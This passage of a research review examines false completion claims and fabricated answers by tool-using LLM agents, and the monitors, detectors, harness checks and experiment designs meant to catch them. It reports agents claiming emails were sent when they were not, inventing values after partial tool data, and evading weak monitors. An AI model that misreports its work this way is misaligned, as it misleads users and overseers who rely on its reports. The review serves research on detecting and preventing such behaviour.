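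The researchers tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite, a closed model of undisclosed size, on two simulated office tasks. The customer task was to create and activate a customer record and send one welcome message, and the invoice task was to record an invoice. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs at the highest of three fault levels.

| Task | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Runs with a repeated action, without wrapper | Runs with a repeated action, with wrapper |
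|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the idempotency key. Every customer run with the wrapper counted as a success even though a fifth of them repeated an action, so the success rate alone can hide duplicates.

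In a separate test on the customer task, checking without retrying succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for retrying blindly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check.

None of these results measure what the agent told the user. But a harness that has checked the sent folder can correct a false failure report as easily as a false claim of success. The developer has to write a separate, thorough check for each kind of action. A check that only tests whether an invoice record exists would miss a wrong amount.

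### Can a trained detector find false statements?

Looking up a receipt works for counts, names and statuses, but a reply may also contain less exact statements. LLM judges could check these, but they were poor at detecting false successes in Advani's tests. *ToolHACE* suggests that a small model can do much better after training on the right examples.

The dataset has 48,741 replies, 11,606 of them for testing. Its detectors read the conversation, the tool's output and the final reply. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors found) into a score out of 100.

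| Detector | Labelling the reply | Finding the exact false words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without examples | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in text based on documents and data | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on *ToolHACE* | 95.4 | 79.0 |

A 2-billion-parameter detector is small enough to run beside the agent's own model. It did much better when trained on errors in tool-based replies than when trained on a different kind of error.

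The closest category to a false completion claim is "missing tool", where the reply mentions an action that no available tool can perform. The trained model scored 94.8 at labelling these replies, compared with 59.4 for GPT-4o. However, most of these replies seem to be offers, such as "I can also book the hotel for you", rather than claims that something has been done. In an early version of the dataset, 99% of the examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". The researchers reworded these sentences to stop detectors from relying on the phrase.

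Most of the errors in *ToolHACE* are also artificial. For comparison, the researchers collected 9,163 replies from four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters and found real errors in 2,155 of them. About 23% of the real errors were of the missing-tool type, compared with 32% of the artificial ones. The artificial errors therefore look reasonably realistic, but the main scores do not measure how well the detectors find real errors.

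The required status line that Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested gives developers a simpler signal, because the harness can read "FAILED" without interpreting the rest of the reply. But the model writes that line itself, so it is not independent evidence.

### Does the check beat withholding answers at random?

If we count only the wrong answers that reach the user, a check that withholds suspicious answers will always look useful. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second model might be just as accurate as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was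 most confident about.

A fair test compares the check with withholding answers at random at the same *coverage*, the share of tasks that still get an answer. If a share w of answers is wrong and coverage is c, random withholding leaves wrong answers on w × c of all tasks.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* applies this test to a rule-based monitor. The monitor withholds an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. GPT-4o mini answered 55.8% of tasks wrongly without it. With the monitor, it withheld 33.5% of its answers and gave wrong answers on 32.8% of tasks. That looks like a large improvement, but random withholding would be expected to leave:

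55.8% × 0.665 = 37.1%

The monitor's choice of answers therefore accounts for only about four of the 23 percentage points. Of the answers users still received, 49% were wrong, compared with 56% without the monitor.

The three small models did no better than chance. All percentages below are shares of all tasks.

| Model | Wrong without monitor | Answered with monitor | Wrong with monitor | Wrong with random withholding |
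|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 66.5% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 44.7% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% | 73.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes 3 (8B) | 43.0% | 86.7% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

A fall in wrong answers can be misleading. With the monitor, Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong answers fell by 24 percentage points, but only 30% of the answers the monitor allowed were right, compared with 45% of the model's answers without it.

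With GPT-4o mini, the rule about repeated errors worked well, since 85% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Only 24% of the answers withheld by the rule about unsupported numbers would have been wrong, partly because that rule counted list numbers and parts of dates as invented values.

These figures rely on the word-matching scores that Gurram criticises elsewhere in the study. When Gurram rescored GPT-4o mini with the stricter validator, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld 186 answers, 100 of which would have been wrong, while 186 answers chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. Some of this gap may come from ordinary variation, because the runs with and without the monitor were separate.

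The monitor also cannot detect an answer invented without a tool call, because there is no tool output to compare the answer with. This makes the monitor a poor remedy for an agent that says it has emailed Ana without calling the mail tool.

Other checks work better than random withholding. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters to score another agent's tool calls. One score compares how likely a call's argument is with and without the user's request. If the request hardly makes an email address more likely, the agent may have guessed the address. The best-scoring half of the calls was 5 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the full set, whereas a random half would be no more accurate on average.

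The method can also reduce the agent's errors. When the researchers returned the score to the agent along with the tool's result, task success rose by about 12 percentage points on one benchmark and about 14 on another. But the method scores tool calls, not final reports, and it failed on tau2-bench, where most errors were actions the agent never attempted.

### What the checks miss

Any check that trusts a tool can miss false claims based on wrong or incomplete data from that tool. Suppose a tool returns the first 50 of 80 unpaid invoices under the heading "All unpaid invoices". The agent emails those 50 and reports that it has sent all the unpaid invoices. The check would accept this report because it matches the tool's output, even though 30 invoices were not sent.

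*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested how such wording affects language models that check answers. The researchers kept the same false answers and changed only the wording of the tool's output. When the wording misrepresented the scope, completeness or certainty of the data, the checkers accepted the false answer in all 90 trials. With clear wording, they accepted none.

Vague claims such as "Everything is taken care of" are also hard to check because they name no action for the software to look up. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often did something real but claimed a broader result. One agent reduced the output of a code-checking program to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms", which shows that the program ran but not whether it found problems. The researchers recommend that a report state the item it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything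 still unverified. Automated checks of such claims produced both misses and false alarms, so they suggest using these checks to help human reviewers, not to replace them.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) makes this more systematic by first deciding what evidence each claim needs. The log can confirm "I called the mail tool", but confirming "Ana's invoice is in the sent folder" requires checking the folder. Even then, the model may describe a verified record inaccurately. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) accepts an action as complete only when its verifier can cite evidence in the record, but it doesn't check every claim in the final reply.

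A false claim may also appear outside the agent's final reply to its user. In Baek and colleagues' test, the agent falsely told a new employee in an email that the staff handbook was attached. A check of only the final reply would miss this. The harness would have to check the email before sending it, for example by looking for the word "attached" and then checking the list of attachments.

Finally, a log cannot confirm or refute claims about actions it does not cover. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes checking the log against the actual changes, and the changes against the log. If the log records a sent email that is missing from the sent folder, the action failed silently. If the folder contains an email that the log lacks, the agent acted outside the log.

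Signing the log does not fill such gaps. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that signatures can show whether someone altered a record but not whether an event is missing. Finding a missing event requires a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through. In their scheme, one proven violation contradicts a claim that every action followed a policy, even if other records are missing. If the records are incomplete and prove no violation, the verdict is "undecidable". If the bookkeeping agent's harness cannot reach the sent folder or the gateway's log, the reply should say that it cannot confirm whether Ana's invoice went out.

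## What experiments would tell the remedies apart?

The results for prompts, fine-tuning and output checks come from different models, tasks and definitions of a false claim, so they do not show which remedy works best. One prompt cut false replies from 14% to 1%, while one kind of fine-tuning cut deception only from 21% to about 18%, but differences between the tests may explain more of that gap than differences between the remedies. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the November 2026 study by Kaynar and colleagues, which tried an honesty prompt, two versions of a checking system and the removal of written reasoning on the same 30 tasks.

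### Several remedies on the same tasks

The tasks used real files, databases and a local web server, and the minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. The researchers injected nine types of fault, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a result with rows missing. Every task had a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool failed. Four models completed 2,100 runs with faults. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and labelled it correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure.

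| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

The 8-billion-parameter model fabricated answers in the highest share of runs, mainly because it failed most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed less than half as often but fabricated an answer in half of its failures.

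The honesty prompt was a short clause telling the agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The checking system, called the Monitor, is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each further step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits an answer, the Monitor runs up to four checks:

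1. If the task asks for a total, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
2. Code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
4. For the remaining answers, Sonnet checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

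After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. The code-only version leaves out the fourth check. An early version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Fabrications as a share of failures | Fabricated when data were partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.6% | 17.3% | 32% | 38% |
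| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 25% | 40% |
| Code-only Monitor | 54.7% | 13.4% | 30% | 41% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 25% | 32% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 47% | 52% |

Agents fabricated in the smallest share of runs with the full Monitor, but they fabricated after the same share of failures as with the honesty prompt. The Monitor had a lower rate per run than the prompt because it helped agents complete more tasks. The prompt made agents more honest about their failures but barely changed the number of correct answers.

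### Silent ingestion

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. The tool had returned only half of the rows, and the agent had added those up correctly. Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for cases like this, where the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives them and uses them in its answer without retrying the call or mentioning a problem.

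When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is evidence against the idea that agents invent answers because many attempts have failed. When calls visibly and persistently failed, agents that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. But the agents chose whether to retry, so these figures don't show that retrying reduces fabrication.

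A more controlled test kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. So the content of the result does affect how often agents fabricate.

The effect was much weaker in the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in 37% of runs after a partial result and 33% after an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% to zero. Clearer errors would therefore prevent few of Llama's fabrications. Qwen3-8B responded much better to a clear "no reliable results" message in the search tests, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

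The honesty prompt fails on partial data because the agent treats the rows it has as complete, so it doesn't classify its answer as invented. The Monitor also fails because it starts only after an error, and a shortened result contains none. It did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. When it did check the answer, it recalculated the total from the same incomplete rows and got the same wrong result.

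The 38% baseline rate for partial data may be too low. The fault fired in 307 of the 324 baseline runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs where the fault did change the result, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

### Does written reasoning help or hurt?

Removing written reasoning raised fabrication in all four models. This seems to contradict *The Reasoning Trap*, where training a 7-billion-parameter model to think before acting made it invent tool use far more often.

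One difference is that the training changed the model's weights, while Kaynar and colleagues only stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B also invented tools somewhat more often when reasoning was switched on without further training.

A better explanation is that the tasks differed. In *The Reasoning Trap*, the model lacked the tool it needed, so it had no result to examine. In the fault tests, the tool returned a result, and an agent that wrote down "this result looks incomplete" could stop before using it.

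Qwen3 would be a good family for testing this, because users can switch its reasoning on and off. Each model would attempt the same tasks with a working tool, with a tool that returns partial data, and with no suitable tool. If the explanation is right, reasoning should reduce false claims with partial data and increase them with no tool. If it increases them in both cases, the benefit that Kaynar and colleagues found probably depends on their models or prompts.

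### What the comparison leaves out

The study did not include fine-tuning, and it tested each remedy separately, so it can't show whether a prompt and a check work better together. It also didn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of using a stronger model. Sonnet is stronger than any of the agents it supervised, and the full Monitor called it about six times per run to review the agent's steps, so an 8-billion-parameter agent with this Monitor partly relies on a larger model. The code-only version doesn't separate the two effects either, because the paper describes it as lacking only the last of the four final checks, and it may have kept Sonnet's advice during the task. A fair test would also include a Monitor that uses a copy of the agent's own model and one that uses no second model.

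The grading is also better at catching invented values than false completion claims. If an agent said only that it had saved its results to a file, the grading counted this as an honest failure because the answer stated no result. It would have given the same label to an agent that falsely claimed to have saved the file. The main results also cover only runs with faults, so they don't show how often a remedy makes an agent report a failure that never happened.

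### What each cause predicts

A better experiment would start from the six candidate causes of false completion claims. For each cause, if it is responsible, one change should remove most of the false claims, while another, similar change should do little.

| Cause | Should remove most false claims | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Put the true outcome in the context | Tell the model to be honest |
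| Information present but unused | Make the model quote the result before it reports | Add more raw tool output |
| No way to report failure | Allow the statuses "failed" and "not attempted" | Tell the model to check the result, but still require an answer |
| Habit learned in training | Fine-tune with rewards that depend on the end state | Fine-tune for equally long on successful runs only |
| Limited capacity | Use a larger model from the same family | Add a failure status |
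| Fault in the harness | Repair the code that reads tool calls | Use a larger model in the same harness |

If the bookkeeping agent still claims to have emailed Ana's invoice after the harness puts "Emails to Ana in the sent folder: 0" in its context, missing information can't be the main cause. If the claims then stop when the developer adds a "failed" status, the agent probably had no acceptable way to report that the invoice hadn't been sent.

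One successful remedy rarely identifies the cause, because some remedies can work on several causes. A firm instruction might suppress a habit learned in training, and a larger model might recover from a harness fault by detecting that the action hadn't happened. The prediction about missing information also assumes that the agent can't look up the outcome. If it can open the sent folder, an instruction or fine-tuning could get it to check there. The right-hand column of the table therefore matters as much as the middle one, because a cause gains support only when the similar change listed there fails.

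Sethi and Kenzhebayev tested a status line that combined a failure status with a list of unusable results. Testing the status alone, the list alone and both together would show which part reduced the false replies.

### Did the model lack the evidence or ignore it?

To tell whether a model lacked information or had it and didn't use it, researchers have to record what the model had seen when it made the claim. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this for a fault that tests almost nothing except false completion claims. An agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation, and the system returns "status: success" but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this only by reading the reservation again.

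Five large models accepted the false success in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In another 27, it saw the reservation only after it had acted on the false success or told the user about it. The other 17 were clear cases of an agent ignoring evidence it had. Counting only false claims would have combined these three groups, although the remedy for most of these runs is to make the agent check the reservation sooner.

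The models differed greatly in how often they reread the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false success once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never did so in 30 runs and accepted the false success every time. In a paired test with four of the models, removing a cue to reread the reservation raised acceptance from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A small change in the interface can therefore greatly affect false claims without changing the model.

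He and colleagues also distinguish between preventing a false claim, revising it later and repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 stopped endorsing the false claim of success. Such an agent has revised its claim, but the customer may already have acted on it. Likewise, if the bookkeeping agent emails an invoice to the wrong Ana, she will still have it after the agent admits the mistake.

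### Separating occurrence from repair

A remedy can make false claims less common or correct them after the model makes them. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) measured these two effects separately. Bronder gave a model a table of five candidates and asked which one qualified, but one decisive entry read "not supplied". The instructions explained that a missing entry was unknown rather than false, and allowed one lookup to find its value. An answer counted as an unsupported claim if the model named a candidate without using the lookup.

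Qwen3-32B did so in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). Bronder then restored each of these conversations to the point just after the claim and continued it in three ways. The continuations had the same format and length and differed only in a single character, a code for what the lookup had found.

| Added result | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
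| Evidence for its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information | Kept the unsupported answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The result with no information serves as a placebo, showing that the model didn't change its answer just because it had another turn or received a tool message. In these cases, the model could use the evidence but hadn't looked for it, which suggests a remedy that triggers the lookup.

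In a separate test, Bronder had software do this. The software tried each possible value of the missing entry and, if the right answer depended on it, ran the lookup before accepting the model's claim. Among 64 responses, it found 21 unsupported claims, of which ten were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The 21 extra lookups corrected all ten wrong answers and left the other 11 unchanged. The software needed no access to the correct answer, so a developer could use a similar rule in a working agent.

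Gemma 4 31B used the lookup in all 512 responses and made no unsupported claims, so its repair rate is undefined. Recording the rate as 0% or 100% would wrongly imply that the experiment had tested whether the model can repair such claims.

The test covers one version of each model and uses artificial tables, and the claims are answers rather than reports of actions, but a developer can still copy the method. After the bookkeeping agent has falsely reported an email, the harness would restore that conversation three times, adding a different message each time: "Emails to Ana in the sent folder: 0", "Emails to Ana in the sent folder: 1" or "Sent folder: no information". If the agent withdraws its claim only after the first message, it can use the evidence. If it ignores all three, more information is unlikely to help. If it withdraws the claim after all three, it is responding to being challenged,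 and could withdraw true claims too.

### Supplying evidence and requiring it

Giving an agent access to evidence is also a different remedy from making it wait for that evidence. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) separated the two using four large models that wrote code to design mechanical parts. Software measured each finished part. A *silent failure* was a valid part that the agent declared done even though it missed at least one requirement.

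| Condition | Silent failures | Claims of completion that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 22 of 156 | 64% |
| Measurements available | 14 of 156 | 68% |
| Measurements required before the claim | 5 of 156 | 96% |

In the second condition, the agent could change its design and declare it done in the same reply, before seeing any measurements of the new version. In the third, the harness accepted the claim only after the agent had seen those measurements. The measurements were otherwise the same. Rodrigues and colleagues credit this rule with the improvement, and the last column supports that explanation. The silent-failure counts are more mixed, with eight fewer failures when measurements became available and nine fewer when the harness required the agent to see them.

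### Testing all the remedies together

None of these studies combines the remedies, but a combination can work when single remedies don't, because false claims can have more than one cause. Suppose an agent falsely claims to have sent an email in 20% of the runs where sending fails. Letting it report a "failed" status lowers the rate only to 19%, because it still doesn't know that the email failed. Telling it the outcome without adding that status lowers the rate only to 18%, because it has no permitted way to report failure. Making both changes lowers the rate to 3%, but a researcher who tested them one at a time would discard both.

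A *factorial experiment* avoids this by testing every combination. With four remedies, each on or off, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Each remedy also needs a comparison version that differs only in the part that is supposed to make it work.

| Remedy | Test version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Start the reply with "sent", "failed" or "not attempted" | An equally long instruction about tone |
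| Context | One line stating what is in the sent folder | A line in the same format with no information |
| Harness | Accept a final reply only when every requested action has a result | Accept a final reply at any time |
| Fine-tuning | Train on true reports of successes and failures | Train for equally long on successes only |

The experiment would run all 16 combinations on the 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3. Using one family removes many of the differences in design and training that confuse other size comparisons. If limited capacity is the main cause, the larger versions should make fewer false claims per failure even with all four remedies off. If the 4B model with remedies makes as few false claims per failure as the 32B model without them, the user doesn't need a larger model to get truthful reports, though the larger model may still complete more tasks. The researchers should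 also repeat the fine-tuning a few times at each size, because a single trained copy may be unusually good or bad.

The test tasks need real successes as well as failures. From the request to email Ana her invoice, researchers could make six versions.

| Version | What the agent receives | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "Sent" | The email went out |
| Signalled failure | "Address rejected" | No email went out |
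| Unsignalled failure | "Sent" | No email went out |
| Misleading error | A timeout | The email went out |
| Partial data | 50 of Ana's 80 invoices, labelled as all of them | 50 emails went out |
| Missing tool | No mail tool | No email went out |

The successes would expose a remedy that makes the agent say "failed" every time. Researchers should report false claims of success and false reports of failure separately, and weight them by how often tools fail in the user's own system. Each fault should have a matching run without it, as in the wrong-argument test in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. He et al. go further and inject a fault only into tasks that the model has already solved without one. This would leave fewer tasks for a 4B model, so comparisons between sizes should use only the tasks that all four sizes can solve.

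The tools in the final test must not appear in the fine-tuning data or in the tasks used to write the prompt. Otherwise, the model may learn that one mail tool often fails instead of learning to read the tool's results. Excluding some types of fault from both would also show whether a model trained on rejected addresses can accurately report a full mailbox.

A program should check the end state, and a language model should record only what the agent claimed, without knowing which remedy was in use. The program also needs auditing. When Rodrigues and colleagues made their checking program stricter, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail, which exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set of runs.

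Asking the language model to do more than record claims is risky. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, two judges agreed only moderately when they sorted runs by type of behaviour, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When the same judges compared answers with the known truth, their kappa was 0.91.

### How many items does the test need?

The simplest comparison runs the same items with and without a remedy. Most items give the same result both times and reveal nothing about the difference. The McNemar test therefore uses only the items that change. If b items improve and c items get worse, its statistic is:

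χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. For example, if 16 false claims disappear and three new ones appear, χ² is 13²/19, or about 8.9.

When few items change, the version of McNemar's test used can determine whether the result is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which 16 patients improved and six got worse. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the "mid-p" version gives 0.035. They recommend the mid-p version because the exact test is too cautious and misses real effects.

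To plan the test, a researcher has to guess how many items will change. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command for planning paired tests, gives a formula that works well as an approximation here:

n = [ (1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)) / d ]²

Here s is the share of items that change in either direction, and d is the share that improve minus the share that get worse. The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of this size, at 80%. If 9% of items improve and 2% get worse, s is 0.11 and d is 0.07:

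n = [ (1.96 × 0.332 + 0.84 × 0.324) / 0.07 ]² ≈ 174

The test therefore needs about 174 items in which the action failed. If a remedy causes false failure reports in 2% of successes and prevents none, the same formula gives about 390 items in which the action succeeded. An experiment large enough to show that a remedy works may be too small to show whether it causes false failure reports.

Both numbers assume that the items are independent, but items that use the same tool may not be. A model that misreads one "queued" message from a mail tool will probably misread the next one too, so ten items with that tool provide less information than ten items with different tools. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about three times as large.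 Bringing it back down to the original estimate would take about nine times as many questions.

If each tool has m items, and the changes on two items with the same tool have a correlation of r, the number of items has to rise by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten items per tool and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the number of items needed rises from 174 to about 490, spread over 49 tools. With five items per tool, about 310 items are enough, but they require 63 tools. Adding tools therefore helps more than writing more requests for the same ones.

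In the mechanical-design study, 14.1% of the 156 attempts without measurements failed silently. If those attempts had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 9.5% to 20.4%. But they covered only 13 tasks, and Rodrigues and colleagues report an interval of 5.8% to 24.4%, which allows for repeated attempts at the same task.

Repeating the same items helps only a little. In Bronder's test, 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim did so in only one of two attempts, so a single attempt is a noisy measure. Averaging several attempts reduces that noise, but not the noise from the choice of items. In an example by Miller, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

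For the full experiment, researchers can use a statistical model that gives each tool its own starting level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one for comparing language models, and it adapts easily to remedies:

score = overall average + effect of the remedy + effect of the tool + remaining variation

The analysis would add a term for each combination of remedies, to detect cases like the imaginary agent that needed both a "failed" status and the true outcome.

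Testing four remedies makes a false positive more likely than testing one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes Holm's correction for this problem. With four remedies, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0125 instead of 0.05. That raises the number of items needed from 174 to about 250, or 700 after allowing for shared tools.

Testing 16 combinations on four model sizes, with 700 failed actions and about 1,100 successful ones, would take about 115,000 runs. For comparison, Kaynar and colleagues ran 2,460 for each remedy. Researchers could start with all 16 combinations on the 8B model and only the unmodified model at the other three sizes, which would take about 34,000 runs. They could then test the most successful combinations on the 4B, 14B and 32B models.
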